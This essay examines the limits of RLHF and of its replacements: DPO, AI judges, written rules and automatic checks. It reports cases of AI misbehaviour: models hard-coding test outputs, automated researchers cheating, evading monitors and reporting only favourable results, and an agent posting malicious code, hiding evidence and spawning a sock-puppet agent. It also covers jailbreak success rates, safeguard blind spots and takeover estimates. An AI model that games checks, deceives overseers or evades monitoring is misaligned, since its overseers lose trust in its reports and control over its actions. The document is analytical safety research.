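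Shida and colleagues tested this on one model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b. They wrote 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories, and tried known techniques for getting around a model's restrictions. A single technique succeeded 14.3% of the time, and a combination of three succeeded 71.4%. They conclude that safety training covers familiar attacks individually but not in combination.

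The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The study also reports the two rates as one category in seven and five in seven, so a single category moves the result by 14 points. One pair of techniques did as well as all three together. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-20b to rank instructions by their source and to reason about safety before answering, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. The claim about redistribution comes from two earlier studies of reasoning, and Shida and colleagues did not test it by comparing the model before and after safety training. Their successful attacks show that this model kept the ability to write harmful text, but not that no training could remove it.

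Shida and colleagues also observed failures without such hostile prompts. On web programming tasks where the model had to pass a set of tests, they report a 66.7% rate of "sabotage", which included returning fixed values that passed the tests without doing the job. They call this the reward hacking inherent in RLHF, though again they had no version of the model without RLHF for comparison.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

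Casper and colleagues base their claim about power-seeking mainly on a set of theorems that began with *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the reward an optimal agent could obtain from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and cares only about its long-run average reward. If we assign ten different rewards to the states in every possible order, being switched off gets the highest reward in a tenth of the orders. In the other nine tenths, the best policy is to avoid it. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for any environment with certain symmetries, roughly those in which one action leads to a copy of every option that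 another action offers, and possibly to others.

The theorems assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of it, and that the agent's policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expected their main conclusions to carry over. "Most" reward functions means most of the possible orderings of the reward values, each counted equally. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, although Turner and colleagues reply that a well-meant reward may still encourage harmful power-seeking.

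Turner and colleagues' theorems give little reason to expect power-seeking from language models trained on single answers. In the basic form of RLHF, the policy writes one answer and receives one score, so it gains nothing later by keeping its options open. In Turner and colleagues' main example, the action that leads to more options loses its advantage when only the next reward counts. The theorems are more relevant to agents trained on long tasks, where continued access and operation can earn reward later.

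The other gap is between a reward and a learned goal. The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, but the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the reward function it was trained on. If trained models often pursue something else, as Casper and colleagues warn, the theorems do not directly describe them. Goal misgeneralisation may still lead to power-seeking, but showing this requires a separate argument about which goals training tends to produce.

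Casper and colleagues extend the theorems to chatbots, suggesting that a chatbot might steer people away from difficult topics, where it earns lower ratings, and that sycophancy might be another form of influence. Steering would increase the model's reward only if training rewarded it for a whole conversation or for its effect on later ones. Power isn't needed to explain sycophancy, because an agreeable answer can earn a higher score immediately.

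### Do trained models seek power anyway?

On a personal website, under the name TurnTrout, Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and prefers a later paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). That paper drops the assumption that agents are even approximately optimal and requires only that a decision-making process be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. This fits trained systems much better, but we still can't tell from a tendency across possible settings how likely any one developer's model is to seek power.

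Philosophers have questioned whether agents will pursue power just because it is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to a catastrophic degree. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish the third claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but suggests that this may predict little about what agents will do.

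Thorstad also doubts that examples such as CoinRun reveal much about language models, which have learned from a vast range of text and can explain why pursuing the wrong goal would be a mistake. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the request, but weak evidence about how a model would act. Anthropic's cheating model appeared aligned in conversation but misbehaved in its programming work.

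Anthropic's separate study *Agentic misalignment* provides better evidence because it tested how models act. It placed them in invented scenarios that left them no harmless way to achieve their goals. The models consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail, although they generally preferred ethical methods when those were available. Anthropic concluded that current safety training "does not reliably prevent" such behaviour, and said at the time that it knew of no cases in real use. The results show that trained models can take harmful steps towards a goal, but they do not show that models seek power by default, because the researchers deliberately removed the alternatives.

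### A limit of RLHF or of machine learning?

Casper and colleagues concede that many of the problems with policies are instances of broader problems in machine learning. One example is goal misgeneralisation, which can occur without human feedback or reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten worked arithmetic examples in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something first.

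The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes goal misgeneralisation as a general way in which models become misaligned, separate from training on a flawed goal. Replacing RLHF with another way of learning from examples would therefore not be enough to remove the problem. Casper and colleagues call a problem "fundamental" if solving it would require leaving RLHF, and it is not clear that goal misgeneralisation qualifies. A developer could keep human feedback and a reward model but train the policy to do well in its worst cases instead of on average, and the result would still fit their definition of RLHF.

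RLHF makes the general problem harder to manage in one respect, because feedback covers only a small share of the situations a model will meet, and the cheapest judgements to collect come from short conversations. The judgements also concern only the model's output. Shah and colleagues point out that a model that does what its designers intended and one that behaves well only to avoid being shut down could act identically throughout training, and so earn the same rewards. They suggest telling the two apart with tools that examine a network's internal computation, but warn that training against such tools might produce a model that deceives the tools as well.

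## Do the methods that replace human feedback escape the same limits?

Developers can leave out parts of RLHF by training on people's comparisons without a reward model, having an AI system make the comparisons, writing down the rules that answers should follow, or rewarding only answers that pass an automatic check. Each change removes some of the problems that Casper and colleagues catalogued. The problems that remain help to show which limits come from human feedback and which come from optimising any imperfect measure.

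### Dropping the reward model

DPO works backwards from the ideal result of RLHF, π₀(y | x) multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescaled, to recover the score from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, and putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives the DPO objective, where w is again the preferred answer and l the other:

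L = − average over pairs of log σ( β log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) )

Training minimises L by adjusting the language model itself. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which gives a predicted preference of 53%. To match a 73% preference, training would have to raise the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's about 22,000-fold.

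DPO avoids PPO's instability and the work of training a separate reward model. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, report that it has matched or beaten PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment and summarising. If developers train once on a fixed set of comparisons, they also avoid the loop in which the policy and the reward model distort each other's data. But DPO uses the same human comparisons as RLHF, so all ten problems with human feedback remain. Misspecification also remains, because DPO relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

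Overoptimisation also persists. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods at seven settings of β, which controls how far a model can move from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Many of the models that could move furthest peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline under a variant called IPO, which penalises a score difference that grows beyond a set size.

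Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons determine. Suppose the starting model gives each of two compared answers a probability of 1%. Training could leave the preferred answer at 1% and cut the other to 0.1%, or it could cut them to 0.1% and 0.01%. The loss is the same either way, because it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. In the second case, nearly all of their original combined 2% has gone to answers that nobody compared. In a small simulation with a single comparison, both compared answers became less likely and some of the others became much more likely.

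A reward model is underdetermined in the same way, but in ordinary RLHF its errors do harm only if the policy learns to produce the answers the reward model overrates. With DPO, the fitted scores are the policy, so any error in the scores is immediately an error in the policy. Developers also lose a possible warning sign, since a model's accuracy at predicting people's choices was almost unrelated to the quality of its own summaries.

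### Letting a model do the judging

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback usually keeps the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that this greatly reduces labelling costs and performs about as well. It also avoids the problem of contractors who are bored or deliberately sabotage the data, and removes much of the trade-off between cost and quality.

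Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which such judges disagreed with people 10%, 46% and 22% of the time. In the early RLHF studies, people disagreed with one another or with researchers on 23% to 37% of comparisons. The tasks differed, but a judge that disagrees with people 22% of the time seems to do so about as often as another human evaluator would, while 46% is well above the human range. The figures don't show who was right in these disagreements.

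When a model replaces human labellers, the pattern of its mistakes matters as much as their rate. If a single model favours confident answers, that bias will affect all its labels, whereas different people make partly different mistakes. Casper and colleagues add that models share weaknesses that people lack, such as vulnerability to some adversarial inputs.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on the much harder task of judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers individually scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% for revised judgements in which they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by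 at least two points out of five, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, about 55, compared with 46 expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agentic tests. The sample is small, so each model's figure could be off by about ten points. The human figure is also an estimate, which Baig and colleagues made by drawing one researcher's score for each proposal. A more common measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

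The researchers' 53% is as informative as the models' 60%. On questions like these, even experts need discussion and heavy filtering before their preferences are consistent enough to test a model against, and using an AI judge does not make the questions easier.

### Who checks the judge?

Casper and colleagues call the deeper difficulty a bootstrapping problem. Suppose a developer uses model B to judge the answers of model A. Model A will learn to produce whatever B rewards, so the developer needs to know that B judges well. But B was also trained on feedback, either from people or from an earlier model C, whose judgment needs checking too. The chain ends either with people, whose feedback has the same limits as in RLHF, or with a model that nobody has checked. Casper and colleagues conclude that AI feedback cannot be a comprehensive solution to alignment.

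The argument rules out a complete solution but not a useful one. A judge needs to give sound verdicts on the answers it sees, not to have good values in general, and a developer can test those verdicts wherever some answers are known to be right or wrong. If B does well on those cases, it may not matter who trained it. The regress is serious when no such cases exist, or when the cases a developer can check differ from the ones that matter.

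### Writing the rules down

Developers can put a judge's instructions in a written document. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI judge can use the same principles to compare answers. Srivastava and Aggarwal consider the method particularly effective for making models harmless. Companies have since written public specifications for their models, which can be used in a similar way.

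A written document reveals some choices that RLHF hides in thousands of labels. Anyone who compared the two sets of instructions for InstructGPT's labellers could have asked why the priorities changed between training and evaluation, but nobody could see that conflict in the finished reward model. A written rule is also easier to change than a dataset.

The document still has to be interpreted, usually by a model. Claude Opus's criteria for "social harmony", for example, rewarded leaving users' factual mistakes uncorrected. A longer document would prevent that error, but no document covers every case, and principles such as honesty and kindness will sometimes conflict. Written rules also leave open whose values should count, though the people who write the rules now decide instead of the labellers.

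### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check some answers without a judge, by running code against tests, comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or checking a formal proof line by line. Researchers call training on such signals reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and according to Srivastava and Aggarwal it improves mathematical and logical reasoning where a program can check correctness. It avoids more of the problems with human feedback than any other replacement because it needs no human evaluators, who have to be recruited and can get tired or be won over by a pleasing answer, and no learned reward model, which can score unfamiliar answers wrongly.

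A model can still pass the check without doing the job. Suppose it has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests contain five lists. A program that stores the five correct outputs passes every test and earns the full reward. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b returned fixed values on some of its web programming tasks, and the model in Anthropic's 2025 study also learned to cheat in training.

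A formal proof closes one part of this gap, because it covers every possible list instead of five. But it proves only the statement that someone wrote. If the statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the statement must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A careful person can get this right for sorting, but nobody knows what the statement would be for a request such as "comfort my friend".

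The same problem affects AI agents that do research to improve a numerical score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. Even when agents didn't cheat, the scores often didn't reflect the purpose of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of code changes, and researchers who read them often came away with a mistaken impression.

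Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that Claude was able to cheat by extracting test answers from a remote service and reporting only favourable results.

### Ten failures with a score attached

The strongest evidence for automatic scores comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce one of ten failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

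For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

For example, going from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any one benchmark score fails to improve. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

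The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

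Several details complicate this result. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise, which is overoptimisation on a small scale. The models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but they used so few test questions that this rule could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

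The best method had the highest score of about 150 attempts, so it was selected partly by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by independent measurement noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. The hidden benchmark corrects much of this bias, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison with people.

Some agents deliberately tried to exploit the noise. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, 26 of them for re-running the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten copied a benchmark's format into the training data while trying to evade the monitor. Eight tried to get a forbidden plan past the AI reviewer that enforced the written rules. One agent reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. Only the re-runs ever worked, and one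 of them ranked among the top three methods for the failure it addressed. The written rules and the AI reviewer held up in this case, but the agents were not trying hard to hide what they were doing.

Here too, the models that act as judges need to be judged themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and graded the simulated conversations used as a final test. Blind spots shared across the Claude models could go unnoticed at every stage.

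### Why models did well on one task and badly on the other

In two studies published in the same month, experienced safety researchers did worse than Chen and colleagues' agents but better than the models in *TASTE*. Part of the explanation is that, in each study, only the side that did better could revise. Chen and colleagues' agents could try an idea, see its score and revise it, but the researchers submitted theirs once. In *TASTE*, the researchers could discuss and revise, while the models had to judge from the proposals they were given.

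The larger difference is that a benchmark can score deceptive answers, but there is no such score for how promising a research proposal is. An agent with 150 attempts and a reliable score needs little judgement, because it can keep the attempts that score best. When the only measure is an expert's opinion, the model needs that judgement itself. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or too rare.

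*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI systems could still lead researchers to believe that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Agents would produce increasingly sophisticated evidence of safety, and the parts that no benchmark covers would depend on the kind of judgement that *TASTE* found lacking. The warning is an argument about future systems, and neither August study tests it directly.

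### How well does the tractable and fundamental division hold up?

All four replacements fall outside RLHF on Casper and colleagues' strict definition, because each lacks either a separate reward model or human judgements of the outputs. They therefore offer a test of the review's ten fundamental problems:

| Fundamental problem | DPO | AI judge, with or without written rules | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
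| Tasks too hard for people to judge | Remains | Remains where the judge does no better | Gone where a complete check exists |
| People can be misled | Remains | The judge can be misled instead | Gone, but a check can have gaps |
| Cost against quality; rich against efficient feedback | Both remain | Both much reduced | Both gone once someone has written the check |
| One person's values; a diverse society | Both remain | Both pass to whoever writes the instructions | Avoided by choosing tasks with an agreed right answer |
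| Reward models misgeneralise from correct labels | Remains, inside the policy | Remains | Gone, because no model learns the reward |
| Reward hacking | Remains | Remains | Remains where the check is incomplete |
| Bad behaviour despite correct rewards; a tendency to seek power | Both remain | Both remain | Both remain |

Reward hacking and the two problems in the last row remain under every replacement method, though the evidence for power-seeking was already weak. These limits come from training against an imperfect measure, or from training on some situations and using the model in others. Calling them fundamental limits of RLHF is accurate, but it may lead readers to expect that another method would avoid them.

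Whether other problems count as tractable or fundamental depends on the definition of RLHF. An AI judge makes preference labels cheap, so the trade-off between cost and quality is tractable if AI feedback is a variant of RLHF, as many method surveys treat it, but fundamental if RLHF requires human evaluators. The definition also determines how to classify the problem of representing personal values if a developer keeps human comparisons but replaces the single score with something richer.

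The label best fits the limits of human judgement. These limits affect what a model learns, and neither DPO nor a written rule removes them. An automatic check can, but only for tasks where someone can state in advance what a correct result is. Models' success on the ten benchmarks and their weakness on research proposals suggest a more useful division than the original one, between work whose quality someone can establish independently of how good it looks and work that people can judge only by its appearance. RLHF and all of its replacements are riskiest for the second kind of work.

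### How much human preference data do developers still need?

In an August 2026 Anthropic document, Chen and colleagues describe having Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data but little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The best set, about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations covering all ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, reached 72%.

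By contrast, Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. Anthropic describes the small dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that ratio counts training examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million. Anthropic does not say how many of them, if any, record a person's preference, so the ratio does not show how much its released models depend on human comparisons.

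The experiment shows that a model can approach the released version's score on this test without a large new set of human comparisons, but not that the two are equally well aligned. The agent selected its best dataset using the same kind of simulated conversation that was then used to measure the result, which favours the agent. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic still put the released model through the full procedure.

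Other developers were still collecting human preferences on a large scale in 2025, for Nvidia's HelpSteer3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o update. In the August 2026 studies, people made fewer, more expensive judgements. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark, and paid their researchers $150 an hour. Baig and colleagues needed experienced researchers, a discussion stage and strict filtering to obtain 92 labels. Both studies used people's judgements to test the models or the methods, so errors in those judgements would affect what the developers believe about a model even if the judgements were never used to train it.

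## Has RLHF become one tool among several instead of the definition of alignment?

Developers now have several ways to shape a model's behaviour besides RLHF, and some use people's judgements mainly for testing. Having more methods does not settle what "alignment" means, since a field can switch training techniques and still call a model aligned because it went through the training. The critical reviews object to defining alignment this way, and each group of reviewers separates the method from the goal at a different point.

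### Separating the method from the goal

Casper and colleagues ask researchers to examine how RLHF as an "engineering tool" relates to RLHF as an "alignment strategy", but they do not define the terms. Suppose, for example, that a hospital uses RLHF to make a chatbot answer patients politely and clearly. RLHF has worked as a tool if patients find the answers better than before. If the hospital then lets the chatbot change prescriptions on the grounds that RLHF has aligned it, the hospital is treating RLHF as an alignment strategy. Patients' ratings are poor evidence that the chatbot can be trusted with prescriptions, because few patients can tell whether a prescription is right. Casper and colleagues think RLHF needs special caution because it optimises for approval, so many of its failures will be ones that people struggle to notice.

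Chaudhari and colleagues express a related gap in symbols. With R* as the true reward and r as the reward model's score, they define

J(π) = average of R*(x, y) over prompts x and the policy's answers y

Ĵ(π) = average of r(x, y) over the same prompts and answers

Developers want to raise J, the average true reward, but can check only Ĵ, the average score from the reward model. Suppose the reward model is accurate on 90% of prompts, and RLHF improves the answers to those by 0.2 points. On the other 10%, the reward model overrates some feature, so its score rises by 1 point while the true reward falls by 3. Ĵ then goes up by 0.28 and J goes down by 0.12. Both averages also depend on which prompts are included. A policy could have a high J on the prompts a company collected and a low J on the prompts its users type, so even a perfect measurement would demonstrate alignment only for one set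 of uses.

Chaudhari and colleagues call a model aligned if it maximises R*, which stands for what people prefer, and they do not question that goal. Their distinction would be enough for someone who thinks alignment means satisfying preferences, but not for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preferences as the target.

The word itself is the subject of Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that rally different groups because each group can fill them with its own meaning. They found researchers using "alignment" for agreement with people's wants, motives, standards, intents, preferences or goals, and sometimes for avoiding a catastrophe. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values in the abstract. A team that trains a model, however, has to decide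 which qualities its evaluators should judge, and who says what those qualities mean. Kirk and colleagues sort projects by these two decisions:

| | Developers define the quality in detail | Evaluators decide what it means |
|---|---|---|
| A broad quality, such as "good" | An early OpenAI project on summaries, which asked for the best summary and explained at length what makes one good | Chatbot Arena, where voters pick whichever answer they find better |
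| Named qualities, such as "safe" | Google's LaMDA chatbot, with a definition of safety based on Google's AI Principles | Anthropic's assistant of 2022, with "helpful" and "harmless" left to crowdworkers |

A developer who used this scheme would have to replace "we aligned the model" with a claim such as "we trained the model to give answers that our crowdworkers, using their own ideas of helpfulness, called more helpful", which is much easier to check. The developer would also have to decide how to treat disagreement between evaluators. If the developers define the quality being judged, two evaluators who disagree may have misread the instructions, but if the evaluators define it, their disagreement is part of the result. Kirk and colleagues point to a 2019 OpenAI paper that takes both positions on a single page, calling the evaluation of summaries subjective and then discussing differences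 between labellers as noise to average out.

"Empty" is too strong, since most of the listed meanings share the idea that a system should do what people want. The scheme also covers only the data. In the CoinRun experiment, the agent ran past the coin even though the designers had specified the reward exactly.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues start from the system safety principle that technical choices about a model or algorithm cannot make a system safe on their own, because accidents also depend on who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision. For example, a chatbot might correctly state the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. That answer may be safe on a ward where a nurse checks the patient's chart but dangerous for an unsupervised user who has already taken several tablets, so a score for the answer alone cannot capture the difference.

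They also take up the "curse of flexibility", an idea from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. A physical machine's parts limit what it can do, which helps keep its designers within what they understand. Software has few such limits, so people build systems whose requirements nobody can state completely. A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case. Nobody can list everything it should and should not do, so nobody can check it against such a list. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues therefore want society to limit the uses of today's general models in the short term, and to write safety requirements for particular settings together with the people affected.

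This is a good answer to anyone who thinks training makes a product safe. But someone still has to examine the model, because an institution can supervise only what its staff can observe. For example, the nurse's check fails if the chatbot has learned to argue convincingly for a wrong dose.

### Layers of protection and their blind spots

Casper and colleagues recommend defence in depth, using several safeguards whose failures are unrelated so that one can catch what another misses. Besides RLHF, they suggest training on inputs that people have designed to cause bad behaviour, detecting unusual inputs, having both the developer and outsiders test the model, and examining its internal computation with specialised tools.

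Suppose a company has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous answers. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous answers are of a kind that none of the three safeguards can detect. Each can still miss 10% overall, made up of that 5% and about one in nineteen of the rest. The share that gets past all three is then

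0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the shared blind spot, because each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous answers either way. The company would have to run all three on the same dangerous answers. Out of 1,000, it should expect about one to get through if the failures are unrelated, and about 50 if the safeguards share the blind spot. Even this test works only if the 1,000 answers include the kind the safeguards can't detect, and people with the same blind spot are unlikely to think of including it.

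Adding a fourth safeguard helps only if it is different:

| Fourth safeguard | Share of dangerous answers that gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 5.01% |
| Misses 10%, with the same blind spot | 5.00% |
| Misses 50%, unrelated to the others | 2.5% |
| Misses 10%, unrelated to the others | 0.5% |

A mediocre safeguard of a new kind helps far more here than another good one of the old kind. Casper and colleagues warn that new kinds may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. If a chatbot's developers use RLHF, have people rate its answers before release, and filter its output with a classifier trained on people's labels, all three safeguards depend on what people notice in an answer, so a persuasive falsehood could get through every one. OpenAI's GPT-4o update partly fit this pattern, since users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release.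 Expert testers provided a different kind of check, but OpenAI overrode them.

The arithmetic also assumes that dangerous answers turn up at random. But someone trying to get round a chatbot's restrictions will look for the blind spot, and a training process that rewards a policy for getting past the safeguards will push the policy toward it. If half of all dangerous answers fall in the blind spot, at least half will get through, however many layers share it. This is a reason for developers to keep some safeguards out of training and use them only to test the result.

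### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders cannot judge whether a company's layers are independent without knowing how it built them. Casper and colleagues therefore list details that companies should give to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications:

| Part of the process | What to disclose | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Pretraining data; selection and training of evaluators; choice of examples; type of feedback; checks on quality and agreement | Inherited biases, unrepresentative or malicious evaluators, poisoned data |
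| Reward model | The loss function and its treatment of disagreement; test results, including attempts to break the reward model | Misspecification and exploitable errors |
| Policy | Test results, including tests for risky abilities such as deceiving people | Bad behaviour that training caused or missed |
| The whole system | Internal and external audits; expected risks and failures; plans for monitoring and correction after release | Whether the company has prepared for failure |

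OpenAI published how often InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another, which let outsiders estimate how accurate its reward model could have been. Anthropic has not published how much human preference data its production procedure uses, so outsiders cannot estimate how far its released models depend on people's comparisons.

In response to the concern that disclosure helps competitors and people who want to misuse the technology, Casper and colleagues argue that a company can usually describe its safety measures without explaining how to reproduce its model, and can otherwise disclose the details privately to auditors. They also discuss how evaluators are treated, noting that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work.

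Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that companies keep changing their released models without announcing what they changed. Researchers therefore struggle to isolate the effects of RLHF, and a single disclosure would not solve the problem because any published description soon goes out of date. The list also reflects the methods of 2023. A company that now uses AI judges or automatic checks would need to add who wrote the judge's instructions and what the checks leave out.

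### What RLHF was for

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on preference learning, largely anticipated the reviewers' main point in January 2023, half a year before the Huawei survey and the review by Casper and colleagues. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defended his work on the method and urged readers to reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress.'" He wrote that research on RLHF, like any other research, needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

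Christiano expected the simple version of RLHF to run into trouble. People would find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions, and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was more interested in remedies, such as having AI systems help people judge, but these also involved learning from expensive human feedback. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic approach was impractical. He worked on RLHF to show that it could be done, so that researchers could observe its failures and work on fixing them. Casper and colleagues quote him as calling RLHF a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder problems.

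On this account, the reviews correct method surveys more than they correct the method's inventor. They also target AI companies and researchers, who, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues write, often claim that RLHF makes models conform to human values. A caveat in a forum post does little to offset such claims.

### Did the basic solution do more harm than good?

Others concerned about AI safety criticized RLHF more harshly, arguing that it made dangerous AI arrive sooner. A raw pretrained model is awkward to use, so making it helpful also makes it profitable. One commenter on Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

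Christiano replied that RLHF had only modestly improved the quality of OpenAI's models. He thought ChatGPT took off because ordinary people could talk to it directly and had not realised how good language models had become. He also thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a similar effect. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the commenter disagreed, arguing that RLHF can train a model for a wider range of tasks, and that writing enough good conversations would have taken much more work and given OpenAI less control over details such as whether the chatbot said anything controversial. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days.

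The dispute depends on what OpenAI would have released without RLHF, which nobody can observe. Christiano's answer, that other methods would have made ChatGPT nearly as successful, also weakens his own case, because those methods would presumably have fixed most of the same everyday misbehaviour. He accepts that they could have fixed much of it. The benefit of RLHF would then lie mainly in what researchers learned from it and the methods they built on it.

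Another objection was that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad but leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano answered that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and that the method would make realistic failures easier to produce. Later work supports his second point, since Wen and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues, produced the misleading models they studied by training on human or simulated approval. His answer is less reassuring about companies, which may be satisfied once the visible problems are gone.

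### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They argued that training gives a model an incentive to score well on a task, which is different from teaching it to help people. The same incentive exists when the score comes from an AI judge or an automatic test, so the warning also applies to most of RLHF's replacements.

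Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete its assigned challenge. It then hid evidence from the person who maintained the code, and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The second opinion seemed independent to the maintainer but came from the same source as the request. The three safeguards share a similar blind spot, but here the agent created it.

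*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and people could not stop them. In an interview published the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Patel summarises him as thinking that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and was speaking for himself. These numbers are one well-informed person's judgement, not the result of a calculation that others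 could repeat.

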